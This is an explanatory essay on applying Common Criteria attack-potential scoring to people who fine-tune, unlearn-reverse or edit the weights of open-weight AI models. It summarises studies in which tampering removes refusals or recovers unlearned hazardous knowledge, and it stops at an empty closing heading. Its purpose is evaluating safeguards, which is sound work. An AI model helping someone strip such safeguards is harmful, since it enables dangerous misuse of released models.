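# Common Criteria attack potential ratings applied to people who modify released AI models

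## Released models, the people who modify them, and what developers assume about them

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Evaluators rate an attack by the effort it requires, a measure called attack potential. Effort also matters when a developer publishes an artificial intelligence (AI) model for anyone to download, because people can alter their copies, including to remove protections against harmful use. Any claim that the model is safe to publish therefore depends on an assumption about how much effort those people can make. Some developers don't state this assumption, and those who do state it in very different ways.

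### Weights, release and modification

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so a person with the weights file and some general-purpose software has a working copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users of a closed model send requests to servers the provider controls and never receive the weights.

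The operator of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse, suspend accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Copies on other people's machines keep working, get no corrections unless their owners install them, and send the developer no record of use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that taking down the download page can still slow the spread of new copies. It adds that users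 can trivially switch off any content filter supplied with the model.

After a model's weights are released, the only remaining protections are those the developer built into the weights, called safeguards. One safeguard is trained refusal, where the model has learned to decline harmful requests. Another is a lack of hazardous knowledge, which a developer can aim for by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

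A modifier is a person or group that changes a released model. Many modifiers have ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a less common language or a specialised profession, but the ones considered here want to use the model for harmful purposes.

Hadley (2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model by training it further on selected data. At each step, software compares the model's output with a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to them. Researchers usually measure fine-tuning in steps or in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates.

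Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The modifier needs a sound scoring rule and enough computing power for the model to make a great many attempts.

Direct weight editing changes a model's weights by calculation, without further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) lists it among the ways of bypassing a model's safety behaviour. A defence that slows fine-tuning may have no effect on direct weight editing.

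Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and found that people could modify every one of them to get past its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. Developers therefore need to be able to say how onerous the work is, and for whom.

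### Safety cases and inability claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in aviation, railways and offshore work also use it. AI companies have begun to adopt it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest by the time Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

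Goemans and colleagues distinguish several arguments a developer could make. The developer can claim that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards (an inability argument), that it cannot do so with the safeguards in place (a control argument), or that it could but will not (a trustworthiness argument). *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) makes secured weights a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the controls or retrain it to behave differently. A developer who publishes the weights therefore gives up both arguments and has to rely largely on inability.

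The template from Goemans and colleagues covers cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which the developer splits into risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method of harm and a target. In one risk model, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators cannot test this directly, so they use proxy tasks, in this case security puzzles with a hidden string of characters to find, and set the score that would match an apprentice's ability. If the AI model stays below that score despite serious efforts to bring out its abilities, the developer infers that it cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level. Starting with the easiest attacks saves work, since an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to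 help with harder ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a similar argument across several dangerous capabilities, with a red line for each.

The UK AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's test scores approach the danger threshold. Clymer and colleagues recommend a wide safety margin because later changes to a system may raise its abilities. For an open-weight model, the margin needed depends on how far a modifier could raise the score, and therefore on what the modifier has to work with.

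### Why the claim needs an attacker budget

An inability claim about an open-weight model is a claim that the model cannot give dangerous help even after modification. The claim is incomplete unless the developer also states the attacker budget, which is the time, money, compute, data, skill and knowledge the developer assumes a modifier has.

A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *C*(*b*) be the highest score on the dangerous task that a modifier with budget *b* can get out of the model, and let *T* be the score at which its help becomes dangerous. The inability claim is then

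*C*(*b*) < *T*.

A larger budget never lowers *C*(*b*), because the modifier can leave the surplus unspent. With no budget, *C*(*b*) is the score of the model as released. With a very large budget, the modifier can retrain the model extensively or build another. Suppose *T* is 50 and the released model scores 10. A modifier with $500 can raise the score to 20, and one with $500,000 can raise it to 60. A developer's claim of inability is then true for the first modifier but false for the second, so an evaluator can check such a claim only if it specifies the modifier.

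Work on safety cases already relies on such assumptions, though often only in passing. Goemans and colleagues write that how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. Light testing may be enough if the attacker is unskilled, but a sophisticated attacker calls for fine-tuning, added tools and repeated rounds of improvement. They also concede that a nation state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities, so even a thorough test could underestimate what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues require testers to argue that they can compete with malicious users, which means first working out who those users are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

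The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. A safeguard can therefore be useful against many users but nearly worthless against these actors, so its assessed value depends on which attacker the developer assumes.

The budget *b* also consists of several quantities, including money and skill. A wealthy group with no machine learning experience has more money than a skilled engineer who owns one graphics processor, but less of almost everything else the job needs, so neither budget is larger in every respect. Ranking these modifiers by strength requires deciding how much skill is worth how much money, and a developer who reports only one quantity has made that decision without stating it.

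### How developers and researchers state budgets now

Some developers specify how much money they assume an adversary can spend. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss for OpenAI before its release. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes an adversary who has technical expertise, the ability to collect suitable data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but lacks the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

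Others measure an attacker's effort by the amount of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material, reports resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and *Deep Ignorance* itself describes the cost of a few thousand extra steps as very small. It suggests that good training data may be the larger expense, and could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert work. A budget measured in steps may therefore leave out the attacker's main expense.

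A deeper objection to counting steps is that developers can write the same mathematical function with different sets of parameters, and two such versions will give identical answers but change at different speeds under the same training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* to this effect, and shows that a change of parameters alone can give an unfiltered model similar apparent resistance with little effort. If that is right, a figure of 10,000 steps depends partly on which set of parameters the developer happened to use. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) still uses the number of steps that fine-tuning requires, while acknowledging that motivated attackers may differ in skill and budget.

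The seven-figure budget and the 10,000-step budget can't simply be converted into each other to see which describes the stronger modifier, because the price of a step varies with the size of the model, the amount of text in each batch and the hardware. Neither unit measures skill.

Many developers release models without stating any budget for the people who might modify them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten most-downloaded language and multimodal model families of 2025, one from each organisation, and found tests of deliberate modification only for gpt-oss. The report on Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, mentions none. A developer may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders then have no assumption to examine. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 37 model families and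 found only one that met all of its proposed standards for testing.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. The most specific comes from the start-up Magic, which describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million in compute. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" and Meta to "high-skilled actors", but neither defines where one skill level ends and the next begins. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor. These descriptions mostly concern the person who would use a model to cause harm, who may not be the person who modified it.

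*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) comes closer to describing the people who modify models. It ranks four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users, who change no weights; skilled developers working with a single machine and public tools; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and well-resourced actors with means comparable to those of a model developer. It attaches no hours or dollars to these levels, so two companies could agree on the label "professional team" and have quite different groups in mind.

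### Common Criteria and the proposed transfer

Security evaluators have shared a way of describing attackers for decades. Common Criteria has historically belonged to a group of nations that have agreed to recognise one another's certificates under an arrangement called the CCRA. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), was first developed as an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, and has a companion volume on evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045.

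An evaluation involves three main parties. The developer supplies the product and a security target, a document setting out what the product should protect and against which threats. The evaluator, normally an independent laboratory, checks the design and documentation, tests the product and tries to break it. A certifying authority, often a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate means that the target of evaluation (the product in a stated version and configuration) met the requirements in its security target to a stated level of assurance, not that the product has no flaws.

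Evaluators consider attack potential when they try to break a product. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) quotes the 2009 edition of the standard, which defined it as a "measure of the effort to be expended in attacking" the product, expressed in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. Evaluators score an attack on elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment, using tables that assign points to each factor. They add up the points to determine how capable an attacker would have to be. A buyer can then compare two products by the strength of attacker each withstood, provided the evaluators applied the tables in the same way.

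Developers might be able to use a rating like the Common Criteria's attack potential to state, in comparable form, what they assume about the compute, data and skill of people who modify their open-weight models. No published scheme appears to rate modifiers this way. The closest is a taxonomy that Zhang proposes for developers to use before release. It places an attacker on a tier for each of six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. The financial tiers, for example, run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to more than six months. Zhang's taxonomy reports the six tiers side by side as a profile, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator would add up points to reach a single rating.

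## How Common Criteria rates an attack

The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook for carrying out a Common Criteria evaluation, gives evaluators the scoring rules in Annex B. It comes from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB), which keeps the standard's texts up to date.

A score represents the effort of creating an attack and showing that it works on the target of evaluation, including building any test equipment. If an experiment gives only a partial result, such as a few bytes of a secret key, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the rest, for instance by measuring some bits in further experiments and trying every possibility for the others. The evaluator can stop once it is clear that an attacker could realistically finish. Sometimes the only way to establish that is to carry out the whole attack and rate it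 by the resources it used.

### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker spends discovering that a weakness may exist, developing a method and carrying out the attack. Evaluators estimate it for the worst case, on a scale from one day or less to more than six months. The scale does not count labour, so a team of ten and a lone attacker who each succeed in a month get the same points for time.

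Expertise means general knowledge of the type of product, the principles behind it and the methods of attacking it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows the techniques and tools for devising new attacks. The top level, multiple experts, applies when the steps of an attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

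Knowledge of the target means information about this particular product. CCMB distinguishes four levels by how tightly the developer guards the information:

- Public information is available to anyone, for example on the internet.
- Restricted information stays within the developer's organisation and with partners who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.
- Sensitive information is available only to members of particular teams inside the developer's organisation.
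- Critical information is known to a few individuals, each of whom needs it for their work.

When an attack uses several kinds of information about a product, Common Criteria rates that information at the level of the most closely guarded kind. If the product is built on public source code, even its detailed design may count as public.

Window of opportunity covers the access to the product that an attacker needs and the risk that someone will notice. Some attacks need long preparation elsewhere but only brief access to the product. With hardware, the number of samples may matter more than the hours of access, because a failed attempt can destroy the device and force the attacker to get another. Access is rated unlimited if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough samples. It is rated easy if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, moderate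 if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult if it takes at least a month or at least a hundred samples.

The remaining level of opportunity, "none", means the attack cannot succeed in the product's intended surroundings. CCMB gives the example of a key that changes every week but takes two weeks to recover. Another example is a site where regular patrols would catch the attacker before the work was finished. That reasoning doesn't apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network, or one whose physical surroundings are unknown.

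Equipment covers hardware, software and anything else the attacker uses. Standard equipment is readily available, such as a free download, a simple attack script or a debugger supplied with the operating system. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, several hundred PCs linked over the internet, or a more extensive attack program that the attacker has to write. Bespoke equipment may need to be specially produced, have restricted distribution or be very expensive, and very sophisticated software can qualify. The evaluator rates equipment as bespoke if separate steps of the attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment, and as multiple bespoke if they need different types of bespoke equipment. CCMB gives no prices for any of these levels.

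### Points and totals

For each factor, the evaluator chooses the level that the attack requires and reads off the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
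| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: no points, attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The score *S* is the sum of the five values:

*S* = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment.

The highest possible score is 19 + 8 + 11 + 10 + 9 = 57. The points for time rise by three for each of the second, third and fourth months, and by two for each of the fifth and sixth. An attack that takes longer than six months gets two more points, no matter how much longer it takes.

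Evaluators can choose an intermediate value when an attack is close to a boundary. CCMB suggests that an attack requiring twenty samples might receive between 1 and 4 for opportunity. Similarly, a product whose developer has altered a publicly available design might receive between 0 and 3 for knowledge, depending on how much the changes matter.

In an invented example, an expert attacking a payment terminal needs three weeks, design documents that only one of the developer's teams can see, a few hours with a single terminal, and specialised equipment. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 4 for equipment, a total of 22.

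### Substitution between factors

An attacker can often make up for a shortage of one of the five factors with more of another. Suppose a proficient person with standard equipment could attack the same terminal by working for two months. The score would be 7 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 18, four points less than the expert's, even though the attack takes more than twice as long. Where attackers have such alternatives, CCMB has the evaluator consider the combination with the lower score.

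Adding points also sets how much of one factor counts the same as a given amount of another. Moving from layman to expert adds six points, and so does moving from one month of work to three. Whether such different things should be added at all is open to question, but every Common Criteria score calculated this way depends on adding them.

An attacker with little skill can usually make less use of sophisticated equipment, so acquiring it may not help. CCMB recognises an exception for tools that skilled people have built and distributed freely, and that others can use with little expertise. It also warns that published information about vulnerabilities can substantially increase what a given attacker can do. The effort an attack requires can therefore fall after a product is certified, even if the product does not change.

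### Motivation

Motivation appears in the definition of attack potential but has no row in the points table. CCMB explains that it can mean the likelihood of an attack, the value of what the attacker wants, or the expertise and resources the attacker is willing to commit. Except in extreme cases, it is hard to derive a probability of attack from a description of someone's motivation. The value of an asset is subjective, since it depends largely on what its owner thinks it is worth.

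The developer considers motivation earlier, when deciding whether to have the product evaluated and how strong an attacker it should withstand. A highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the skill and equipment needed, so the developer should assume a higher attack potential. An attacker with considerable resources but little motivation may not be willing to use them. The developer therefore uses motivation to decide what means to assume an attacker has, and the evaluator scores only those means.

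### From a score to a verdict

Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, named AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A developer claims one of them in the security target, and the evaluator checks whether the product meets it. The band of a successful attack determines which levels the developer can still claim for the product.

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
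|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 and over | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

Each band is named for the attacker needed to break the product, so the product resists only weaker attackers. For example, if the lowest-rated successful attack falls in the High band, the product has resisted attackers up to Moderate.

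AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to an attacker with Basic attack potential. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator searches public information for known weaknesses and tests for them. At AVA_VAN.2 the evaluator also receives design documents and analyses them without a fixed plan, drawing on experience of similar products. AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers and a more focused analysis of anything in the documents that has raised concern, such as an unusually complex interface. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require resistance to Moderate and High attackers respectively, and a methodical analysis whose structure the evaluator specifies beforehand. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search of public information also covers conference papers and university theses.

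Developers can also claim one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL1 to EAL7), which are ready-made packages of requirements. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) lists the vulnerability analysis in each level. EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. A product certified at EAL4, the middle level, with no additions has therefore had to resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers.

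To reach a verdict, the evaluator begins by listing attack scenarios, each of which is one complete way of defeating the product in its operational environment. CCMB groups the weaknesses to look for under five headings:

- bypassing, which means getting around a security function;
- tampering, which means corrupting or disabling it;
- direct attack, such as guessing a password;
- monitoring, such as inferring a secret from a chip's power consumption;
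- misuse, which can result from instructions that leave users with an insecure configuration.

The evaluator analyses each scenario on paper and calculates its score. Where necessary, the evaluator then runs a penetration test to confirm or disprove the analysis, and documents the test so that another evaluator could repeat it. Finally, the evaluator looks up scores in the table of bands only for the scenarios that defeated the product.

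The rule for passing can be written compactly. Let *T* be the lowest score that a successful attack may have at the claimed level. *T* is 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. The product passes if

min *S*(*a*) ≥ *T*,

where *a* ranges over the successful scenarios. It also passes if no scenario succeeds. The minimum means that one cheap attack is enough to fail a product that has withstood a hundred others, and that the evaluator cannot offset a weakness in one place against unusual strength in another.

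CCMB illustrates the rule with a product whose developer has claimed AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to High attackers. The evaluator breaks the product's security with an attack worth 21 points, which is in the High band. The product has therefore shown resistance only to Moderate attackers, so it fails. The same attack would have been acceptable if the developer had claimed AVA_VAN.4. In the invented case of the payment terminal, the expert's attack at 22 points is compatible with AVA_VAN.4 but the slower one at 18 is not, so an evaluator who overlooked the slower attack would wrongly pass the terminal.

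Evaluators can skip calculating a score for a potential weakness when an attack is plainly within the assumed attacker's reach or plainly beyond it, but they have to rate any weakness they establish is exploitable. They may also depart from the table for reasons it does not cover, such as an attack that relies on an unlikely coincidence. They have to consider weaknesses together, since one may make another easier to exploit. A product can therefore have lower resistance overall even if each weakness on its own suggests high resistance.

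### Declaring an attacker and rating an attack

Common Criteria rates attackers and attacks on the same scale. The developer uses it to state what attackers are assumed to have, and the evaluator uses it to determine what an attack needs. The evaluator then compares the two to reach a verdict.

The declaration appears in the security target or in a protection profile, which is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product. The declaration's author considers who might attack the product and in what circumstances, using a risk assessment done outside the Common Criteria process. The author can simply state that attackers have, for example, Moderate attack potential. CCMB also allows a more detailed declaration, already close to a profile of the attacker, that gives levels for individual factors. The author might specify, for example, that attackers are experts in the technology and have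 access to specialised equipment.

To derive the level from the points table, an author scores every attack that must not succeed and takes the highest score, because the product has to withstand the strongest attacker it was meant for. If that score falls in the Moderate band, the product must resist at least Moderate attackers, and the author can choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The evaluator instead looks for the lowest score among attacks that do succeed, because a real attacker can choose the easiest route.

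For an open-weight model, the attacker budget corresponds to the developer's declaration under Common Criteria. OpenAI described an attacker when it assumed an adversary with a seven-figure compute budget for gpt-oss, while a study that reports how much fine-tuning it took to remove a safeguard describes an attack. These figures can be compared only if they cover the same factors, which is a reason to put them on one scale.

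### Weaknesses that remain after a pass

A product can pass evaluation with known flaws if attackers of the assumed strength cannot exploit them in the product's operational environment. CCMB calls these flaws residual vulnerabilities, and a stronger attacker might be able to exploit them. Exploiting one requires at least Enhanced-Basic attack potential at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, Moderate at AVA_VAN.3, High at AVA_VAN.4, and beyond High at AVA_VAN.5.

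The evaluator isn't expected to search for weaknesses that only attackers stronger than the evaluation level assumes could use. At AVA_VAN.1, for example, the evaluator need not test beyond what a Basic attacker could manage. If the evaluator notices a harder attack from experience, the evaluator records it in the evaluation technical report, which documents the laboratory's work and conclusions. The report may therefore list few residual vulnerabilities even if many exist.

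For each exploitable or residual vulnerability, the evaluator must report where the idea for the attack came from, which security requirement the attack defeats, and whether the vulnerability is exploitable in the product's environment. The report also gives the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed, with the points for each. Readers can then see how the evaluator arrived at the total and question one value without rejecting the others.

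Whether a vulnerability counts as residual also depends on the environment described in the security target. An attack that involves opening a device's case may be impossible in practice if only authorised users can get near the device, but a device with the same flaw in a public place lacks that protection.

### Guessing a pass number

CCMB works through one full calculation, for a product that controls access to a network from widely scattered terminals. Users identify themselves with a pass number of four to six digits, which must not repeat a digit or contain a run of consecutive digits such as 7, 6, 5, 4. Nobody controls who approaches a terminal or how long they stay.

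The evaluator assumes the worst case, a user who picks only four digits. With no repeats there are ten choices for the first digit, nine for the second, eight for the third and seven for the fourth:

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040.

Seven of these are rising runs, from 0123 to 6789, and seven are falling ones. Removing them leaves 5,026 possible numbers.

The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but the count of wrong attempts resets after five minutes. An attacker can avoid the lock by making five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average, an attacker finds the right number halfway through the list, after 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours (2,513 ÷ 60). Trying every number takes about 84 hours, which is less than a week.

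CCMB concludes that a layman with standard equipment, no special knowledge and easy access could succeed within days, and gives the attack a score of 1. That score is below Basic, so CCMB gives the attack no rating.

Neither statement fits the tables. The Basic band starts at 0, so a score of 1 is Basic, and there is no lower band. The total of 1 is also doubtful. An attack lasting between a day and a week gets 1 point for time, and easy access adds 1 more, for a total of 2. But easy access is defined as less than a day, so 42 hours of access would be moderate, which is worth 4 points and brings the total to 5. A score of 1 is correct if access is unlimited, which would suit terminals that nobody watches, but the example specifies easy access.

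All three totals are in the Basic band, so the product fails at every level whichever is right. The choice would matter with longer pass numbers. If every user had to choose six digits under the same rules, there would be 151,190 possibilities, and the average attack would take about 52 days, which scores 7 points for time. If the evaluator treats access to the terminals as unlimited, the total stays at 7 and the attack is Basic. If the evaluator goes by the length of access needed, which is more than a month, opportunity is difficult and adds 10 points. The total is then 17, which is Moderate, and the product could meet AVA_VAN.3. The definitions do not specify which reading of opportunity to use, so two evaluators who agree on the facts of the attack could disagree about whether the product passes.

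### Corrections and adjustments to the tables

The Common Criteria website lists the 2022 methodology as current, and its *Publications* page makes the latest errata mandatory. Version 1.2 of the CCMB's errata, dated 15 October 2025, has four entries for Annex B, which correct only cross-references. The pass-number example and both tables are unchanged.

CCMB describes the points as "not mathematically proven" and calls the tables examples that may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. It advises evaluators to consult the evaluation authority about such changes. The authority can also require a different approach, but otherwise evaluators should use this one whenever they need to calculate attack potential. Users of the scheme are therefore relying on a convention rather than a measurement, and their ratings are comparable to the extent that they all apply the same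 version in the same way.

The 2022 methodology labels the annex "informative", meaning that it offers guidance. The fourth edition of the parallel international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, was published in May 2026 (ISO, 2026). That edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), now labels its annex on vulnerability assessment "normative", which makes it part of the standard's requirements. The points and bands above are from the 2022 methodology.

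Some technologies have their own rules for rating attacks. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists a separate document on applying attack potential to smartcards, which scores finding an attack and repeating it as two phases. Artificial intelligence may also get its own rules. ISO/IEC (2025) describes a planned standard, ISO/IEC 25959, that will contain an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, the type of machine learning that also underlies language models. The intended uses include face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, but the scope allows others. According to the programme for ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a session at the annual Common Criteria conference, eight national standards bodies supported the project. The standard's table could show how evaluators adapt the five factors to a trained model,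 but an attack on a face recognition system can consist of showing it a misleading image, which, unlike modification, doesn't change the weights.

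## What counts as a successful modification

An evaluator can rate an attack only after deciding what would count as success. In Common Criteria, success means violating a security functional requirement, which the developer writes into the security target in response to a stated threat, policy or assumption. For example, a payment terminal might be required never to reveal a customer's PIN. An attack that makes the terminal print blank receipts would then get no score unless another requirement covered receipts.

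For an open-weight model, the inability claim could serve as the requirement. A modification then succeeds if it raises the model's score to the danger threshold *T*. Before anyone can apply this rule, the developer has to say which ability the score measures, and modifiers may have quite different goals.

### Three goals

Removing refusals makes a model do things it could already do but was trained to decline. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests for dangerous help, while versions stripped of refusals complied with up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons hardly changed.

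Recovering a capability means restoring something the developer tried to keep out of the released model. The developer may have suppressed it after training (unlearning) or filtered the training data so that the model never fully learned it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model that had scored 70% on the same biology test. Its score fell to between 24% and 32%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions. After the most effective tampering, seven of the eight unlearned models scored between 57% and 71%. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could undo the unlearning, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

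Adding a capability means giving the model an ability it lacked at release for a reason other than safeguards, such as the model being too weak. For example, OpenAI tried to raise gpt-oss's abilities in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it.

Recovering a capability and adding one can look alike, since a modifier might fine-tune on biology papers to do either. But an evaluator can compare a recovered capability with that of the model before unlearning, or of a similar model trained on unfiltered data. An added capability has no such reference, so the evaluator can only compare it with *T*.

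The same weights can get very different ratings depending on the modifier's goal. Suppose a model programs competently, refuses to write malicious software, and has almost no knowledge of power station control systems. The modifier has the weights and needs no inside information, so the knowledge and opportunity factors both score 0.

| Goal | What the modifier needs | Points | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
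| Remove the refusal to write malicious software | One day, a proficient person, free software | 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 | Basic |
| Add the ability to plan an attack on a power station | Five months, experts in machine learning and in industrial control, a very expensive computing cluster | 15 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 7 = 30 | Beyond High |

Removing the model's refusals, an attack rated at 3 points, is enough to defeat a developer's claim that the model will not write malicious software. It does not defeat the narrower claim that the model cannot help attack a power station, because the modified model still lacks information about control systems. If the released model had contained that information, the same 3-point attack would have defeated both claims. A rating of 30 for "the model" is therefore meaningless unless it is given with the claim it applies to.

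### Writing a success criterion

A success criterion is the measured result at which a safeguard counts as defeated or, if the modification adds a capability, at which the model counts as dangerous. It has to specify a test, a passing score, how much general ability the model must keep, and what help the modified model may use.

The test has to suit the goal. The biology test is a poor measure of refusals, because its questions are mostly harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues also take the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D, so they get an answer even from a model that would have refused. Che and colleagues used the biology test for unlearned models, but they tested models trained to refuse with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores how far an answer complies with a harmful request.

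The passing score can decide whether a modification counts as successful. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, tampering defeated seven of the eight unlearning methods if success means scoring at least 50% on the biology test. It defeated six if the model must regain nine-tenths of its original score of 70%, and one if it must regain all of it. None of these thresholds is obviously right, and an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results can make a defence look strong or weak.

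General ability matters because crude tampering can leave a model willing to comply with harmful requests but too damaged to be of much use. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 models by researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, counts tampering as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. It allows a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful under one form of fine-tuning also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

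Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may sometimes succeed without meeting this limit. A modifier who wants one narrow kind of help might accept a model that has become worse at everything else. A relative limit also depends on the model's starting score. One defence in the study reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it, so a modifier could stay within the limit and still have a poor model. A criterion could avoid both problems by setting a minimum score on the abilities that the harmful task needs.

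Multiple-choice tests can miss damage as well. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to remove refusals typically made its answers to harmless open-ended questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, a drop that did not appear in multiple-choice scores. Editing the weights directly to remove refusals caused little of this damage.

The criterion also has to specify whether the modified model may use web search, other software or documents supplied by the modifier. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge may still be able to apply it when someone pastes in the relevant papers, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* could. Suppose *T* is 60 and a model scores 30 alone but 65 with a folder of papers. If the criterion allows the papers, the claim fails without any change to the weights, and the evaluator rates the effort of finding the papers. If the criterion excludes them, the developer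 has made a narrower claim about what the weights contain.

For the invented model, a usable criterion might be that a modification succeeds if the model, with web search but no supplied documents, completes at least 12 of 20 simulated control-system tasks and keeps at least 80% of its original score on a programming test. Two laboratories using this criterion would be rating the same event even if they disagreed about whether 12 is the right number.

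### From a partial result to useful help

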